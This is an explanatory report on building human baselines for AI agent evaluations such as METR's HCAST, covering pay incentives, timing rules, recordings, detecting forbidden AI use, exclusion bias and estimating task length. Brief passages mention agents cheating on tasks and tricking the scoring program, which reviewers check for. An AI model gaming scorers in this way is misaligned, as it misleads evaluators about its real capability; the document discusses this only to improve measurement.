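Penalties discourage guessing too, but they have to be fairly large. In the example, a wrong submission has to cost Dana more than about $93, nearly an hour's pay, before she is better off checking. The penalty also makes it riskier to stay on the hard task. If all her failures on that task ended in wrong submissions, the advantage of leaving would grow from $155 to $195. Good engineers might refuse such terms, especially if they suspect that the automatic scorer sometimes rejects correct answers.

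METR used rules instead of money to prevent guessing on its shortest questions. On multiple-choice questions, staff could select only one answer, so they could not click through the options until one worked. On fill-in questions, they could try again until they got it right or chose to skip. Retries would also suit some longer tasks. A hasty guess would then do little harm, because the clock would keep running until the person had a correct answer. However, agents would need to be allowed the same number of tries, and retries would make tasks with only a few possible answers too easy.

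A minimum working time keeps people from leaving early but cannot make them try. Dana gains $100 on average by working instead of sitting idle, which may be enough for someone who has to be there anyway. The minimum has to apply only to giving up, because otherwise nobody could record a fast success. Anyone who wants to leave could then submit nonsense, so evaluators would also need a penalty or a quality bar. The penetration-testing study came close to such a minimum by requesting ten hours of work. METR's 16 hours were a total across tasks, so they did not stop people from moving from one task to another.

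Evaluators could also assign each person a task and reserve a block of time for it, with no other task available until the block ends. Dana would then stay on the hard task unless she valued her free time at more than $133 an hour, and would check her answer unless she valued the free hour at more than $148. Fixed blocks would be less flexible, which could put off people who fit METR's tasks around another job. They would also bring back the incentive to stretch out the work, because finishing early would no longer lead to another paid task. METR could remove that incentive by paying for the whole block when someone succeeds early, though this would make guessing a little more attractive.

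METR has come closest to this approach in its fixed-time studies, RE-Bench and the November 2026 pilot. Participants can't earn a bonus by submitting sooner. They can still leave early, however, and the RE-Bench pass mark excludes anyone who stopped before seven hours. If most of them were doing badly, the pass mark is higher than it would have been had everyone stayed.

Under the terms in the last row of the table, people who fail still earn a fee if they work the agreed time and then explain what went wrong. Adding this fee to the advertised terms would not work well, because it would take $221 to keep Dana on the hard task, and she would then earn more by failing than the $200 she would get for a slow success. Without the speed bonus, a $120 fee is enough to keep her on the task. Even if all three baseliners failed, the fees would total $360, less than the $400 METR would save by dropping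 the speed bonus.

METR's practice of splitting the speed bonus when everyone fails loosely resembles this idea, but METR pays it only if nobody succeeds and doesn't require an explanation. A useful account of a failure would cover what the person had tried, what was blocking them, whether they lacked a particular skill, and how much longer they thought they needed. Reviewers would have to check it against the recording, perhaps for half an hour per attempt, because someone could otherwise collect the fee by inventing a plausible explanation. METR could then tell an engineer who had run out of ideas from one who had never used the required tool, and count only the relevant failures in the human success rate.

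## Running and recording an attempt

An attempt begins when the baseliner logs in to a fresh copy of the environment the agent works in. On Vivaria, the platform METR used for HCAST, the baseliner does this remotely and then opens a text file containing the task, according to METR's *How to start a task environment*. METR now recommends that new projects use Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

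In Inspect, a person can take the model's place and work with the same tasks, scoring program and sandbox (an isolated Linux system). UK AISI's *Human Agent* uses the example of a security puzzle in which the person looks for a hidden piece of text. They log in through a terminal or code editor and control the attempt with commands. `task instructions` displays the task, `task stop` pauses the clock, `task start` restarts it, and `task submit` sends in the answer. Someone who is stuck can type `task quit`, which leaves the answer blank.

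### Giving people and agents the same conditions

METR generally gives people the same instructions, tools and access as the agents, but even matching the instructions is easy to get wrong. Some benchmarks put part of the instructions in the agent's scaffold instead of the task description, so a person who sees only the description misses that part. The puzzles in UK AISI's example had to be rewritten for this reason before people could attempt them.

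Small differences in conditions can change the result of a comparison. *HumanVQA* asked 153 people questions about pictures, varying how long they saw each picture and whether they read the question first. Within a single benchmark, these changes moved human accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. No programming task would have such an extreme time limit, but the number of answer options mattered just as much. People scored 16 to 21 points lower with a benchmark's original two to five options than with only two.

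Identical material can also be harder for a person to see. On V\*, a benchmark for finding small details in large pictures, the published human score is about 99%, while participants in *HumanVQA* reached 61% at best. The two studies used different answer formats and numbers of questions, but much of the gap is probably because *HumanVQA* participants saw the pictures at a fixed size and could not zoom in. *HumanVQA* recommends allowing zoom on such tasks or labeling the human score as limited by the display.

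Requiring people and agents to use identical interfaces would make some comparisons less fair. An agent can do all of METR's HCAST tasks by typing commands and editing text, but few engineers would choose to work that way for eight hours. UK AISI lets people use their preferred editor, and a web browser outside the sandbox if the task allows web access. The person and the agent can then reach the same information and change the same files, each through an interface that suits them.

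People have an advantage over agents on graphical software. Rein said on AXRP that METR's tasks are almost entirely text-only, and that agents' time horizons were only a couple of minutes on OSWorld, a benchmark that involves clicking through ordinary programs.

People can still struggle with an interface they have never seen. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) had 517 people explore small grid worlds on a web page, after a tutorial on the interface and a comprehension test. The worlds advanced three to eight steps a second even if the person did nothing, so someone who stopped to think for ten seconds missed 30 to 80 steps. If an agent gets one turn per step and can think for as long as it likes, the task is harder for the person than for the agent.

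Agents also read and type much faster than people. METR attributes part of the agents' speed to looking up fewer things and often writing a program in one go. An agent's speed does not distort a time horizon, which uses only the human's time and the agent's success rate. Human fatigue does affect it, because a tired person takes longer or gives up. Breaks reduce fatigue, but a person may solve the problem during a break, while the clock is stopped.

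### When the clock runs

Suppose Ana has to train a small model. She spends 10 minutes reading the instructions, two hours typing code, 30 minutes reading documentation, 90 minutes waiting for the model to train, 40 minutes at lunch and 20 minutes typing her answer. Her recorded time depends on the clock rule:

| What the clock leaves out | Recorded time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 310 min |
| Reading the instructions | 300 min |
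| Breaks | 270 min |
| Breaks and waiting for programs | 180 min |
| Any time more than 3 minutes after the last keystroke | about 150 min |

All of these rules except the first resemble ones that evaluators have used. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), which tests models on web pages and games that keep changing, participants read the instructions for as long as they wanted and then pressed Start. The task appeared only then, so they could not begin it early. But the instructions for a programming task often contain most of the problem, so with unlimited reading time people could design a solution before starting the clock.

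METR let baseliners take breaks whenever they wanted, but its advertisement did not mention long-running programs. Ana could therefore have declared a break while her model trained, which would have cut her time to 180 minutes. She would have lost $150 in hourly pay but improved her chance of the speed bonus. If some baseliners do this and others don't, their times will differ even when they work at the same speed.

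METR's *Quality Assurance*, a guide for people who test new tasks before METR uses them, does tell testers to pause the timer while they wait. That makes sense if task length is supposed to measure labor, but it leaves out the skill of avoiding long waits. A good engineer may save an hour of training by trying an idea on a small model first, and pausing the timer hides that saving.

The guide also encourages testers to use AI. METR relies on testers' times for some tasks that lack reliable baselines, and Kwa and colleagues note that these runs did not follow strict baseline conditions. If the testers followed this guide, their times are probably shorter than a baseliner's would be, which would make agents look weaker on those tasks than they should.

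The penetration-testing study by Lin and colleagues used the keystroke rule, counting time as active if a participant had typed within a three-minute window. It found that active time did not correlate with success. A rule like this is easy to automate, but it leaves out most of the time people spend reading. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how much time people had. That figure is much more useful if developers also explain how they counted the time.

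Evaluators can count actions instead of measuring time. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules players have to discover for themselves. According to *VISTA* (2026), its human baseline for each level is the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, so time spent thinking before a move doesn't affect the count. Counting actions works here because a move in a game is the same for a person and an agent. Actions are less comparable in programming, where an agent may write 200 lines with one command. Rein said on AXRP that he had become more pessimistic about counting actions on METR's tasks.

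ARC-AGI-3 participants attended 90-minute sessions, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a median of 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones, so over half of the unsuccessful attempts ended long before either limit. Longer limits would not have helped those players unless they also had a reason to continue.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, limited people to five hours per challenge and asked them to report their own times. It told them that their pay did not depend on the time they reported, which removed one reason to lie, but people can still misremember how long they worked.

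Evaluators also have to decide what feedback a person may get before submitting. Inspect has a `task score` command, off by default, that shows the score a possible answer would get. It lets a baseliner find out that an answer is wrong and keep working, so agents need the same option. A more limited setting checks only the answer's format. In UK AISI's puzzle, for example, it can require the right prefix and brackets without revealing whether the answer is correct. This prevents failures unrelated to the task.

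Evaluators also need a rule on repeat attempts. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI work, allows each person one attempt per task in the role it advertises as *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks (Train AI Models Part Time!)*.

### How baseliners spent their time

METR counts the time participants spend reading the instructions and working out how to submit. In the 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, those two activities took 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. Recalling half-known information took over 25% of the time across all tasks.

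The time spent on instructions and submission is roughly fixed, while the time spent on recall probably grows with the task. The table assumes five minutes for instructions and submission, which is the middle of the range for a ten-minute task, and a quarter of the total time for recall.

| | Ten-minute task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and submission | 5 min (50%) | 5 min (1%) |
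| Recalling information | 2.5 min (25%) | 120 min (25%) |
| Everything else | 2.5 min | 355 min |

Only a quarter of the ten-minute task is left for solving the problem. At the upper end of METR's range, the two kinds of overhead would take all ten minutes, so either the two overlap or people spend less time on recall in short tasks.

The fixed overhead makes agents' progress look slower. By METR's timing, an agent that advances from ten-minute to eight-hour tasks has increased its horizon 48-fold. Without the five minutes of overhead, the increase is from 5 minutes to 475, or 95-fold. That is one more doubling over the same period, so the doubling time would be about 15% shorter. Instructions for long tasks may take longer to read, but even half an hour would be only 6% of an eight-hour task.

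Recall time probably makes up a larger share of some tasks than others. A task that requires three half-forgotten tools takes a person a long time but may be easy for an agent that knows the commands, which would explain some of the variation in agents' success on tasks of equal length. If the share were the same for every task, removing recall time would shorten every horizon by a quarter without changing the trend.

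These figures are rough. Kwa and colleagues call the survey small and do not report how many of the 50 attempts were on short tasks. A larger survey would take a lot of work, since 50 attempts of average length last about 225 hours.

Evaluators could reduce the overhead by giving each baseliner a trivial practice task, so that they learn how to submit before any timed work. Evaluators could also log when the person finishes reading and first changes a file, then report task length with and without the reading time. The reading time would be approximate, because people often return to the instructions later.

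### Timing tasks that take seconds

METR's usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each recorded time. Ten extra seconds hardly matter on an hour-long task, but they would make a two-second question look six times as long. METR therefore built a separate web app for SWAA, its set of single-step questions. Staff read the general instructions first, and the timer covered only reading the question and choosing an answer.

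Web software can be accurate enough to time brief displays. In *HumanVQA*'s logs, pictures meant to appear for 80 milliseconds stayed on online participants' screens for a median of 83.9 milliseconds.

The app accepted only one selection on multiple-choice questions, but people could still guess correctly by luck. Because METR averages only successful times, a lucky guess can make a question look shorter. If three people take three seconds each and a fourth guesses correctly in half a second, the geometric mean falls to 1.9 seconds. Lucky guesses were probably rare, since only 13 of the 249 SWAA attempts failed. With four options, a blind guess fails three times as often as it succeeds, so even if all 13 failures were blind guesses, only about four successes would be lucky guesses. The number could be slightly higher, because METR had dropped five draft questions that more than one person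 got wrong.

METR's time horizons combine human times measured in two ways. The measured time excludes general instructions for tasks under a minute but includes them for longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in agents' success rates between the two sets of tasks. The change in timing method may contribute to it, but the tasks also differ in kind.

### What recordings capture

Besides screen and audio recordings like METR's, evaluators can keep records that are cheaper to store or easier to search, but every kind has gaps:

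| Record | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal session | Commands and their output | The browser, and edits made in a graphical editor |
| Screen video and audio | Pages visited, edits, speech, long pauses | A phone or second computer, notes on paper |
| Keyboard and mouse events | The exact time of each action | What the person was reading |
| Written progress notes | What the person thinks they have achieved | Anything they forget or leave out |

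Inspect records terminal sessions by default. If a baseliner asks a chatbot for help in an ordinary browser and retypes the answer, the recording shows only someone typing correct code. *ABC-Bench* asked people hired through the freelance site Upwork to turn on the site's time tracker with screen capture, to confirm their hours and that they had not used AI. Screenshots at intervals would miss a chatbot window that was open only briefly.

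A screen recording doesn't show what a person is thinking, so twenty minutes without a keystroke could be careful reasoning or a phone call. Prolific's recording tool, described in *New in Agentic Eval* (Saab, 2026), adds spoken narration to the screen and input records. It can also pause and resume, so it suits tasks that last several days. Narration helps reviewers understand gaps in activity, but talking may slow people down, so it is safer in a trial run than in a timed attempt.

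### Consent, privacy and storage

Recording a home computer for eight hours can capture private messages, passwords and another client's code. Audio can also capture family members who never agreed to take part. Evaluators can avoid much of this by supplying a remote desktop with its own browser and recording only that, although they would see even less of what happens on the person's own machine. Pausing the recording during breaks also protects privacy, but it hides any work the person does while the clock is stopped.

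*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends telling participants how researchers will process their data and log their interactions, and notes that consent is harder in remote studies. Baseline participants also need to know who will watch the recording, how long the evaluators will keep it, and what happens to their pay if they withdraw. They should learn this before the trial task, because someone who has spent a day trying to get the job will find it harder to refuse.

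Consent should also cover whether anyone may train AI on the recording, since an engineer might agree to be timed but not want a model to learn from how they work. Saab describes Prolific's tools as capturing enough detail "to train or evaluate against", and Mercor's advertisement has "Train AI Models" in its title, although the work it describes serves as a benchmark.

The recordings are sensitive for evaluators as well, because they show the task and its solution. If they leaked into training data, a model could pass without having the skill, and the evaluators would have to replace the task. Mercor requires a non-disclosure agreement, and METR tells testers in its guide to keep files private and to stop AI tools from training on their data. At one gigabyte an hour, recordings of all 2,529 hours of human work in the 2025 study would take up a manageable 2.5 terabytes or so, but one person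 would need more than a year of full-time work to watch them.

### Finding broken tasks first

According to METR's guide, the first version of a task often has bugs. A missing file can make the task impossible, or a loophole can let an agent cheat. METR therefore asks someone other than the author to attempt it. This person should have reasonable skill in the field, no special knowledge of the solution, and the same resources as an agent. If the task comes from something like a completed homework assignment, the author can skip the full test but still has to submit wrong, partial and good solutions to check that each gets the right score.

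For very long tasks, METR accepts a shorter test in which the tester reads the instructions, explores the environment, describes a plan and estimates how long the whole task would take. METR allows hints and partial solutions, which help the tester reach later steps where bugs might otherwise go unnoticed.

A full test does not always save money. In the earlier pay example, METR would pay about $1,600 for three baseliners who all failed a four-hour task. A four-hour test at $100 an hour costs $400, so it saves money only if more than a quarter of tasks are broken. An hour-long test saves money if it catches a fault in more than one task in 16. These figures exclude the agent runs wasted on a broken task and the damage to the results if nobody notices the fault.

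*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in fields such as consulting and corporate law, tested 96 of its tasks, a fifth of the total, with experts who had not written or reviewed them. The experts did the tasks from scratch and found minor problems in 10%. The researchers then applied the fixes to the rest of the benchmark. This works for faults that recur, such as an ambiguous phrase in many prompts, but would not correct a wrong number in the scoring guide of an untested task.

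A pilot should test the procedure as well as the task. The guidelines for randomized trials recommend piloting everything, including the timing, on people who will not take part in the main study. They also suggest having some of these people think aloud or answer questions afterward, to check that they understood the instructions. For a baseline, the pilot should include a break, a long-running program and a submission in the wrong format, because the rules for timing and scoring tend to be unclear in these cases.

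Anyone who tests a task this way can no longer provide a baseline for it. When only a few available people can do a specialized task, evaluators may prefer to have a less qualified person test it with hints and save the experts for the timed attempts.

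## Reviewing attempts, excluding invalid ones and reporting the result

A reviewer has to decide whether each attempt counts towards the human success rate. It counts if the person followed the rules, even if they failed to reach the target score. It is invalid, and is excluded, if someone broke the rules or something went wrong with the set-up, because the result then does not show how hard the task is. If five people succeed at a task and five fail, the success rate is 50%. If the reviewer then excludes three of the failures as invalid because those people did not seem to be trying, the rate rises to 71%.

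Reviewers can settle most cases by looking at the conditions of the attempt and ignoring how it ended:

1. Did the environment, the instructions and the scoring program work as intended? If a fault got in the person's way, the attempt is invalid. If staff fixed the fault while the clock was stopped and the person lost nothing, the attempt stands.
2. Did the person break a rule? If not, the attempt is valid, however badly it went.
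3. Could the breach have changed the score or the time? If it clearly could not, the attempt stands, with a note. If it could, the attempt is invalid. If the reviewers cannot tell, they mark the attempt as doubtful.
4. Did the valid attempt reach the target score? If not, it is a failed attempt, and the reviewers record whether the person submitted a wrong answer, gave up, ran out of time or had to stop.

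| What happened | Ruling |
|---|---|
| A forbidden chatbot wrote part of the solution | Invalid, even if the attempt failed |
| An AI answer appeared above the search results and the person closed it | Valid if it had no bearing on the solution, otherwise doubtful |
| A missing file made the task impossible | Invalid |
| The person had to leave for good after three hours | Failed, but it shows only that success would have taken longer than three hours (statisticians call such an attempt censored) |
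| The person misread clear instructions | Failed |
| The instructions were incomplete or ambiguous | Invalid if this affected the work |
| The person tricked the scoring program | The same ruling as for an agent that did this |
| The person gave up | Failed, whatever the reason |

Misread instructions are hard to judge because the reviewers may have written them. Reviewers can check whether other people, or the agents, made the same mistake. Sometimes the evaluators are clearly at fault. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the prompt they gave people on one virology benchmark, so people who omitted what that section asked for had not misread the instructions.

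When evaluators correct a task, they also have to decide whether old attempts at it still count. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. METR left the human time unchanged for 27 of the 40. The changes may have been too small to affect those times, but an old attempt should count only if the person would have done the same work under the new definition.

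A broken environment is harder to recover from with people than with agents. METR often restarts agent runs when the infrastructure fails, and the agent begins again with no memory of the earlier run. A person who starts again already knows the instructions and perhaps part of the solution, so evaluators usually need someone new.

METR's reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the agent tricked the scoring program, and change the scores where necessary. If evaluators count such a run as a failure, they should also count an attempt as a failure when a person tricks the program. Dropping the person's attempt as invalid would raise the human success rate, even though the same behavior lowered the agent's. METR's task lengths would not change, because they depend only on successful attempts.

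A partial ban on AI requires a closer review than a total one. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, gave its 24 human experts an AI model for writing code but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Using a model therefore does not by itself show a breach, and a reviewer needs to read what the expert asked it. Missing a breach also matters more here because the human baseline for each task is the best attempt, so a single invalid attempt can set it.

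### Detecting AI use

Screen recordings provide the most direct evidence of whether participants used AI when it was banned. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), which describes a METR trial, reports AI use in 3 of 54 labeled recordings of tasks on which it was banned. At least one case appeared to be accidental. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The sample also excludes a developer whom the researchers had removed for widespread cheating.

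Watching every recording in full takes a long time, but reviewers can use logs of typing, pasting and window changes to decide where to look. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested several such signals on 250 people who filled in an online survey about drones. The strongest signal was copying text out of the survey and pasting at least ten words of outside text into it.

| Signal | Result in the survey | Use on a programming task |
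|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Together with people's own admissions, it flagged every answer the researchers suspected | Engineers often paste from documentation, so reviewers have to find the source |
| Telltale words in pasted text | One paste included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in the chatbot's interface | Strong evidence, but rare |
| Switching windows often | Agreed with the main signals for about 80% of people, but with many false alarms and misses | Weak, because people look things up |
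| Finishing quickly | Suspected AI users took longer, with a median of 10 minutes compared with 6 | Weak, because some engineers are simply fast |
| Missing keystroke data | 14% of people when the researchers disabled pasting, perhaps because they had tampered with the page | A reason to check the recording |

Xu and Malkin did not know for certain who had used AI, so these results show how well the signals agreed with one another and with the researchers' judgment, but not how often the signals correctly identified AI use.

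Their main method would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer. They thought few people would do this, since retyping saves no time on a short survey. But on a long programming task, someone might retype in ten minutes a solution that would have taken hours to work out.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording the time between key presses, the use of the backspace key and any attempt to paste, even where pasting is disabled. A person copying from a phone would probably type steadily, make few corrections and rarely stop to test half-finished code. An expert who has solved the same problem before might work in much the same way. Reviewers can use the typing pattern to decide which part of the recording to watch, and the evaluators can then ask the person to explain the code.

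Text that appears without any typing is also suspicious. When Xu and Malkin had AI browser agents fill in the survey, Claude triggered no keyboard events and Perplexity's answers registered as pastes.

Software meant to detect AI-written text provides much weaker evidence. Xu and Malkin cite one study that found such detectors completely unusable and another that found even the best unreliable in realistic conditions. A third was more favorable, but its method required long written answers and separate training for each question. Detectors may do even worse on code, because two competent engineers can easily write the same ten lines.

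Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many people if few had cheated. Suppose 6 of 100 attempts involved forbidden AI, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag about five cheaters and nine honest people. A flag might justify watching a recording, but it should never be enough to exclude an attempt.

Human readers are not reliable either. In the drone survey, two raters judged whether each answer came from a language model. They accepted the answers of 11 people whom the main signals had flagged, and suspected 6 people whom the signals had not flagged.

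Blocking AI tools reduces the need to check for AI use but does not remove it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners. They supplied the laptops and blocked language models on the devices and the network for the group without AI. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in that group said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study.

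### How exclusions can bias a baseline

Researchers disagree about what to do once they find AI-written work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-generated responses, about 39% rejected the submissions, the same share blocked the workers, and 14% treated the responses like any others. If evaluators make this choice after seeing the results, they can change the baseline without meaning to.

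Checking only the successful attempts can distort the success rate, even though METR's task lengths depend only on those attempts. Suppose ten people attempt a task and six succeed. Two of the six used a forbidden chatbot, and so did two of the four who failed. Excluding all four invalid attempts leaves four successes in six, but excluding only the invalid successes leaves four in eight, which understates the success rate.

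| Attempts checked | Attempts left | Successes left | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Successes only | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 6 | 4 | 67% |

If reviewers check only the successful attempts, they exclude the cheaters who succeeded but count the ones who failed as honest failures, which makes people look less capable than they are. Reviewers also miss failures caused by a broken environment. The task length is the same in the last two rows, so evaluators who report only task lengths may never notice the problem.

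Reviewers who see the completion times before deciding which attempts to exclude can bias the estimate of task length. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dana finish a task in 60, 90, 120 and 240 minutes, and each left the recorded window once for two minutes without explanation. A reviewer worried about AI use might look hardest at Ana, because she was the fastest, and exclude her for the unexplained gap. A reviewer who thinks four hours is far too long for the task might instead exclude Dana for her gap.

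| Attempts used | Task length (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| All four | 112 min |
| Without Ana | 137 min |
| Without Dana | 87 min |

Each reviewer could point to a real gap in the recording, yet their task lengths differ by a factor of almost 1.6. Time horizons based on these lengths would differ by the same factor. Reviewers probably suspect AI use more often in fast attempts than in slow ones, and excluding the suspected attempts would make tasks look longer and agents more capable.

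### Safeguards

Evaluators can prevent much of this by writing exclusion rules before the first attempt, with thresholds where possible. For their analysis of how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues dropped recordings that were broken for more than 10% of their length, or that differed from the developer's self-reported time by more than 20%. Such cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but a reviewer cannot apply them more strictly to a person whose time looks wrong. If the rules don't cover a case, the evaluators can add a rule, apply it to every attempt and report that they added it late.

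Reviewers should also not know the result, but anyone who watches a whole recording will see how long the person took and probably whether they succeeded. One reviewer could therefore watch the recording and describe each incident in writing, leaving out the time and score, and a second reviewer could rule on the description alone. Given "The person left the window for two minutes and returned without pasting anything", the second reviewer would make the same ruling whether the person was Ana or Dana.

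Two independent reviewers catch more breaches than one, and having two also shows how often they disagree. If each notices 70% of breaches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they notice 91%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both would miss some of the same breaches, such as the use of a second computer outside the recording. METR has several people check the agent runs that it flags, and human attempts deserve the same care.

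Watching every recording in full twice would be expensive. Reviewers could instead watch the flagged parts of every attempt, plus full recordings of a random sample of successes and failures. The sample would show how much the flags miss. Becker and colleagues labeled recordings covering 29% of the developers' working hours but started with the shorter ones, so the rate of forbidden AI use they found may not hold for long tasks, where people have more to gain from cheating. They planned to check one in ten of the labelers' submissions and offered a $250 bonus for accurate timing.

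Paying people for excluded attempts makes the decision to exclude easier, because a reviewer may hesitate to reject a doubtful attempt if doing so would cost someone a day's wages. Becker and colleagues removed a developer for cheating but still paid them in full.

Finally, evaluators should report the results with and without the exclusions. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows why. The researchers first analyzed all 153 people, then repeated the analysis without the 25 who had dropped out or missed too many sessions. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, the results were:

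| People included | Success with AI | Success without AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| The 128 who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 80% | 63% | 0.025 |

Leaving out 25 people turns an inconclusive result into a statistically significant one at the usual 5% threshold. Only 4 of those 25 had succeeded at the task, so removing them raised the success rate in both groups. People may also have stopped coming because their experiments were going badly, in which case excluding them partly selects for success. Hong and colleagues reported both analyses and based their main conclusion on the full group. Leaving out the four people who admitted using AI did not change any of their conclusions.

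### What METR's counts leave out

Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes out of about 460 HCAST attempts in their appendix, and the same 286 out of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together in the main text. The extra 98 or so attempts may have been on RE-Bench, where people had no target score to reach, so METR may not have counted any of them as successes. The paper does not confirm this.

The appendix also doesn't say how many of the roughly 174 attempts METR dropped were failures, how many had problems such as forbidden AI use, and how many were on HCAST tasks outside the study. Readers therefore cannot calculate the human success rate from these totals or tell how common cheating was. The success rate would be 62% if all the dropped attempts were failures, but 74% if 100 were failures and the other 74 were invalid or on other tasks.

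The totals don't show how fast the invalid attempts were either. Removing 20 of the fastest attempts would increase the task lengths, but removing 20 that took about as long as the rest would hardly change them. It would also help to know whether METR reviewed failures as carefully as successes, and how many people withdrew before starting.

Becker and colleagues excluded 54 of their 128 recordings, leaving 74. They do not say how many they excluded for each reason, but they found only three cases of cheating, so broken recordings and mismatched times must account for nearly all the exclusions. If METR's other studies are similar, better recording software would save more attempts than stricter policing of AI use.

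### What to report

Poor reporting of human baselines is common. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They assessed each study against a checklist of their recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline, which drew on research into measurement and AI evaluation. According to the paper's lay summary, most of the comparisons between people and AI "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies had too few people, or in effect gave people and AI systems different tasks.

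The *HumanVQA* audit described earlier found a similar pattern. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, 47 gave a numerical score, but only one stated the screen resolution. The auditors marked missing details as "Not Specified" to distinguish them from details that did not apply. If a report doesn't mention exclusions, readers can't tell whether there were none or nobody checked. Evaluators can prevent this by writing "none" instead of leaving the item out.

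The table below lists the information a reader needs to interpret a human baseline for an AI agent. Several items come from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, including the requirement to justify comparing different statistics for people and AI, such as the best human score with the average AI score.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| People | Number, qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and matched them to tasks |
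| Task | The version people received and any differences from the agent's version |
| Conditions | Time limit, when the clock ran, software, internet access, feedback before submission |
| AI tools | The exact rule, any permitted models, how the evaluators enforced the rule |
| Pay | The full formula, including bonuses and pay for excluded attempts |
| Success | The target score or fixed time, and how the evaluators chose it |
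| Review | The share of successes and of failures reviewed, the number of reviewers, what they knew about the result, how often they agreed |
| Exclusions | The rules, when the evaluators fixed them, any later changes |
| Result | The statistic, the number of attempts per task, the spread, the result with and without exclusions |
| Gaps | Tasks without a usable human result, and what the evaluators used instead |

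The report should also show how many people remained at each stage, from recruitment to the attempts included in the reported result. Medical researchers use a standard chart for this, the CONSORT diagram, and Hong and colleagues included one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* gives a very short version: of 424 participants, four failed attention checks and 420 remained. Participants were also told not to rely exclusively on AI, but the paper lists no exclusions for breaking that rule, so readers cannot tell whether everyone followed it.

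A flow count for an agent baseline could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| People who applied or whom the evaluators approached | 90 |
| Withdrew after learning the terms, including the AI ban | 12 |
| Did not pass the trial task | 30 |
| Passed but never started a task | 8 |
| **People who made at least one attempt** | **40** |
| **Attempts started** | **160** |
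| Invalid: fault in the task or environment | 9 |
| Invalid: forbidden AI use or another breach | 7 |
| Doubtful | 4 |
| **Valid attempts** | **140** |
| Failed: wrong answer | 17 |
| Failed: gave up | 19 |
| Failed: ran out of time or had to stop | 12 |
| **Successes used for task length** | **92** |

These numbers give a human success rate of 66%. Including the four doubtful attempts would put it between 64% and 67%, depending on how many reached the target score. The evaluators would still need to recalculate the task lengths with those attempts included, because one more success could considerably change the result for a task with only three.

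## Turning attempts into a task length

Suppose five people attempt the same task. Ana, Ben and Chloe solve it in one, two and four hours, respectively. Dana gives up after three hours, and Emil is still working when the eight-hour limit stops him. All five attempts are valid, and the evaluators need a single task length.

METR would use only the three successes and take their geometric mean, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours. Other defensible methods give longer answers:

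| Method | Task length |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's method) | 2.0 h |
| Ordinary mean of the successes | 2.3 h |
| Geometric mean of all five times, as if Dana and Emil had succeeded when they stopped | 2.9 h |
| Failures censored, exponential model | 3.4 h |
| Failures censored, log-normal model | 3.6 h |

An agent that passes this task half the time would have a 50% horizon of 2 to 3.6 hours, depending on the method.

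### Why METR uses the geometric mean

Taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms of the times. Kwa and colleagues chose it because baseliners' times are roughly log-normal (that is, their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve) and because it predicted the agents' results better than the ordinary mean. It is also less sensitive to one slow person. If Chloe had taken eight hours instead of four, the ordinary mean would have risen by 57% and the geometric mean by 26%.

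Switching to the ordinary mean would increase METR's averages by about 25%, according to its January 2026 note. The two means are identical for a task with only one success, so the switch would increase the estimated lengths only of tasks that several people had solved.

### What the failures add

The third row of the table needs no statistical model. Dana would have needed more than three hours and Emil more than eight, so if all five had continued until they succeeded, the geometric mean of their times would have been above 2.9 hours. METR's 2 hours is therefore too short for this group, though it may be right for a group that excludes Dana and Emil.

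Evaluators can get an estimate instead of a lower limit by using survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive. It treats Dana's and Emil's attempts as censored, so each counts only as evidence that success would have taken longer than the time spent.

The simplest version, the exponential model, assumes that everyone still working has the same chance λ of succeeding in each short stretch of time. The probability of still being at work after t hours is then e^(−λt), and the likelihood of a success at exactly t hours is λe^(−λt). Multiplying the terms for all five people gives

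λ³ × e^(−λ(1 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 8)) = λ³e^(−18λ),

which is largest when λ = 3/18. The group put in 18 hours of work and produced three successes, or one success every six hours, so the estimated mean time is 6 hours.

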